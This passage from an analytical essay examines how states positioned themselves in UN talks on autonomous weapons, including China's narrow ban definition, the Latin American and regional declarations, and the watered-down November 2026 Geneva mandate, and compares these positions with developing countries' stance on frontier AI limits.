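- nobody can stop it once it has started
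- it attacks regardless of the conditions or the target
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected

Hardly any army would want a weapon it could not call off, if only because the weapon might turn towards the army's own troops. A swarm of drones that chose its own targets but could be recalled would fall outside China's definition. The proposed ban would therefore require China to give up almost nothing, and most of the weapons that worry other governments would remain legal.

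China's last criterion is close to what AI researchers call loss of control. China has therefore accepted, in an arms forum, that machines can develop in ways their makers didn't expect and that governments should sometimes ban such machines. It has not proposed a similar ban on commercial AI models.

By November 2026 China had expressed support for, or at least willingness to accept, a new protocol in Geneva, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026). This is compatible with its earlier abstentions, since a protocol could adopt China's definition.

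### Pakistan and the regional declarations

Pakistan was the first country to call for a ban on autonomous weapons, in 2013. In the Security Council in 2025, its defence minister asked for a ban on military AI that operates "without meaningful human control". Governments have not agreed on a definition, but the phrase usually means that a person understands what the weapon will do, decides on the attack and can stop it. Pakistan's ban would be much broader than China's proposal because it could cover weapons that can be switched off, which China's would not.

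Pakistan also has a strategic interest in such a ban, because India spends several times as much on defence and could probably buy or build autonomous weapons faster. Pakistan has been less willing to give up anti-personnel landmines, which are cheap and help it defend its border, and it has never joined the 1997 treaty that bans them.

Latin American and Caribbean governments have gone further than the General Assembly. In February 2023, representatives of more than 30 of them met in Costa Rica and adopted the Belén Communiqué, which calls for urgent negotiations on a legally binding instrument with both prohibitions and regulations. This "two-tier" approach would ban weapons that people can't adequately control and restrict the rest, for example by limiting where and for how long they may operate. Caribbean states issued a similar declaration that September, and West African states issued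 one in Freetown in April 2024.

These declarations are better evidence of support for binding law than the Assembly votes, because their signatories explicitly asked for it. But a later government can change its country's position. In 2023 Argentina and Nigeria joined a mostly Latin American group that submitted a complete draft protocol in Geneva. Two years later, under President Javier Milei, Argentina abstained on the Assembly's resolution and voted against one of its paragraphs.

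### The Geneva agreement of November 2026

António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations. On 22 October, 50 states, including Brazil and Mexico, proposed an expert group that would negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and then report a draft, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), another summary of Guardian reporting. Brazil also joined Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in proposing treaty talks. Pakistan said the review conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, faced a decision that "makes or breaks the credibility of this convention".

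Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all the important parts of the text in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. Supporters then offered a "framework protocol", and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

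At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 a.m., delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the reference to prohibitions.

Løvold, whose publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States in his headline. Diplomats quoted by the Guardian accused Russia of filibustering but thought the American delegates were looking for a compromise. But the Americans were also reluctant to accept a binding treaty, and Bot Mutiny reported that they had proposed taking five years to work out a mandate.

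The final agreement of 21 November gives experts two years to draw up a text, but governments did not decide whether it would be legally binding. The UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), while campaigners called the mandate watered down. Both views are reasonable. Governments had previously agreed only to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument, so a mandate to draw one up is progress. But they must still agree by consensus, so Russia or the United States can stop the draft from becoming law.

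On the last day of the conference, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair because countries outside the convention couldn't take part in the negotiations, Bot Mutiny reported. Developing countries can therefore want limits on AI weapons and still object to how other governments negotiate them.

### Who would bear the cost

A ban on autonomous weapons would mostly restrain countries that can already build them. A treaty might force the Pentagon to cancel programmes, but Costa Rica has no army and would give up nothing. This difference helps explain the divisions in Geneva. The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported that most states favoured a binding agreement but that countries with the technology, including the United States and Russia, were reluctant.

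The division isn't perfect, though. Ukraine depends heavily on drones, yet the Guardian described it as open to a protocol. Autonomous weapons could also help weaker armies. A country that can't afford fighter aircraft might buy thousands of small drones, and a drone that guides itself keeps working when an enemy jams its radio signal. Some developing countries that support a ban would therefore be giving up a cheap defence they might want later. But that loss is uncertain and in the future, while the leading military powers' loss would be immediate.

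Some governments hesitate when a limit would apply to their own forces. On the day in November 2025 when the First Committee voted on autonomous weapons, it also voted on a text about AI in nuclear command systems. The sponsors asked nuclear-armed states to keep humans in control of any nuclear use. Klare reported 115 votes in favour, 8 against and 44 abstentions, much weaker support than for the other two texts. India, one of the nuclear-armed states the request addressed, later abstained in the full Assembly.

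Limits on frontier AI could harm developing countries in ways that limits on autonomous weapons would not. They might delay a model that a hospital in Nairobi wants to use, or stop an Indian company from training a competing model. Autonomous weapons have no such civilian use. A government can therefore support a weapons treaty because it fears the weapons and still oppose limits on frontier AI because it wants the technology.

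Türkiye has done roughly the reverse. It exports military drones and has a successful industry to protect, but it has no frontier AI company. It abstained on the 2025 weapons resolution and, according to the Guardian report, preferred a non-binding agreement in Geneva. Yet it signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal to control frontier models and wants a UN convention on AI.

The lists of supporters also suggest that the two positions have little to do with each other. Stop Killer Robots listed nineteen members of the Group of 77 among the co-sponsors of the 2025 weapons resolution, and none of them was among the five members that supported the frontier appeal at its launch. Lists this short would have no overlap by chance a little under half the time, so this isn't evidence that the two groups are opposed.

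The votes are even less useful for prediction. All five countries voted for the weapons resolution, but so did 151 others, including India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan, which were not on the appeal's launch list.

Two of the co-sponsors later moved towards frontier AI rules. Sierra Leone joined the Paris Call in November 2026, and Barbados hosted that month's AI safety summit. A government that supports one kind of limit may be easier to persuade about the other, but it would still want to know what it would lose by accepting the second.

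### What would make the two cases alike

A rule on frontier AI would most resemble a weapons ban if it prohibited a specific harmful use and left ordinary uses alone. Dario Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons does this, since health ministries don't need such weapons. A general limit on capabilities would be less similar, but it would come closer if it restrained the leaders first and let latecomers catch up. Whether it did so would depend on details such as compute thresholds and licensing terms.

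Developing countries would also need a part in writing the rule and some assurance about access. Governments in Geneva tried to give such an assurance in 2019, when they agreed on guiding principles which say that measures on autonomous weapons should not hamper progress in peaceful autonomous technology or access to it. An agreement on frontier AI could include the same principle, although it would be harder to apply because the same model may be both useful and dangerous.

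The resemblance could also arise if the weapons treaty were changed to restrict sales of the chips, cameras and image-recognition software used in autonomous weapons. Farmers check crops with drones that contain similar parts, so India and Brazil would have the same reason to worry about the treaty as they have about export controls on AI chips, even if they wanted the weapons banned.

A treaty negotiated outside the Geneva convention would be a better test of what developing countries are willing to give up. Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people from AI weapons will now have to look elsewhere. Without the consensus rule, supporters could write a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and probably India would stay out. Developing countries that ratified it would be accepting a limit that the strongest armies had refused. Governments also negotiated the landmine treaty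 outside Geneva's consensus rules. Brazil, South Africa and most other developing countries gave up a cheap weapon by joining it, although the United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.
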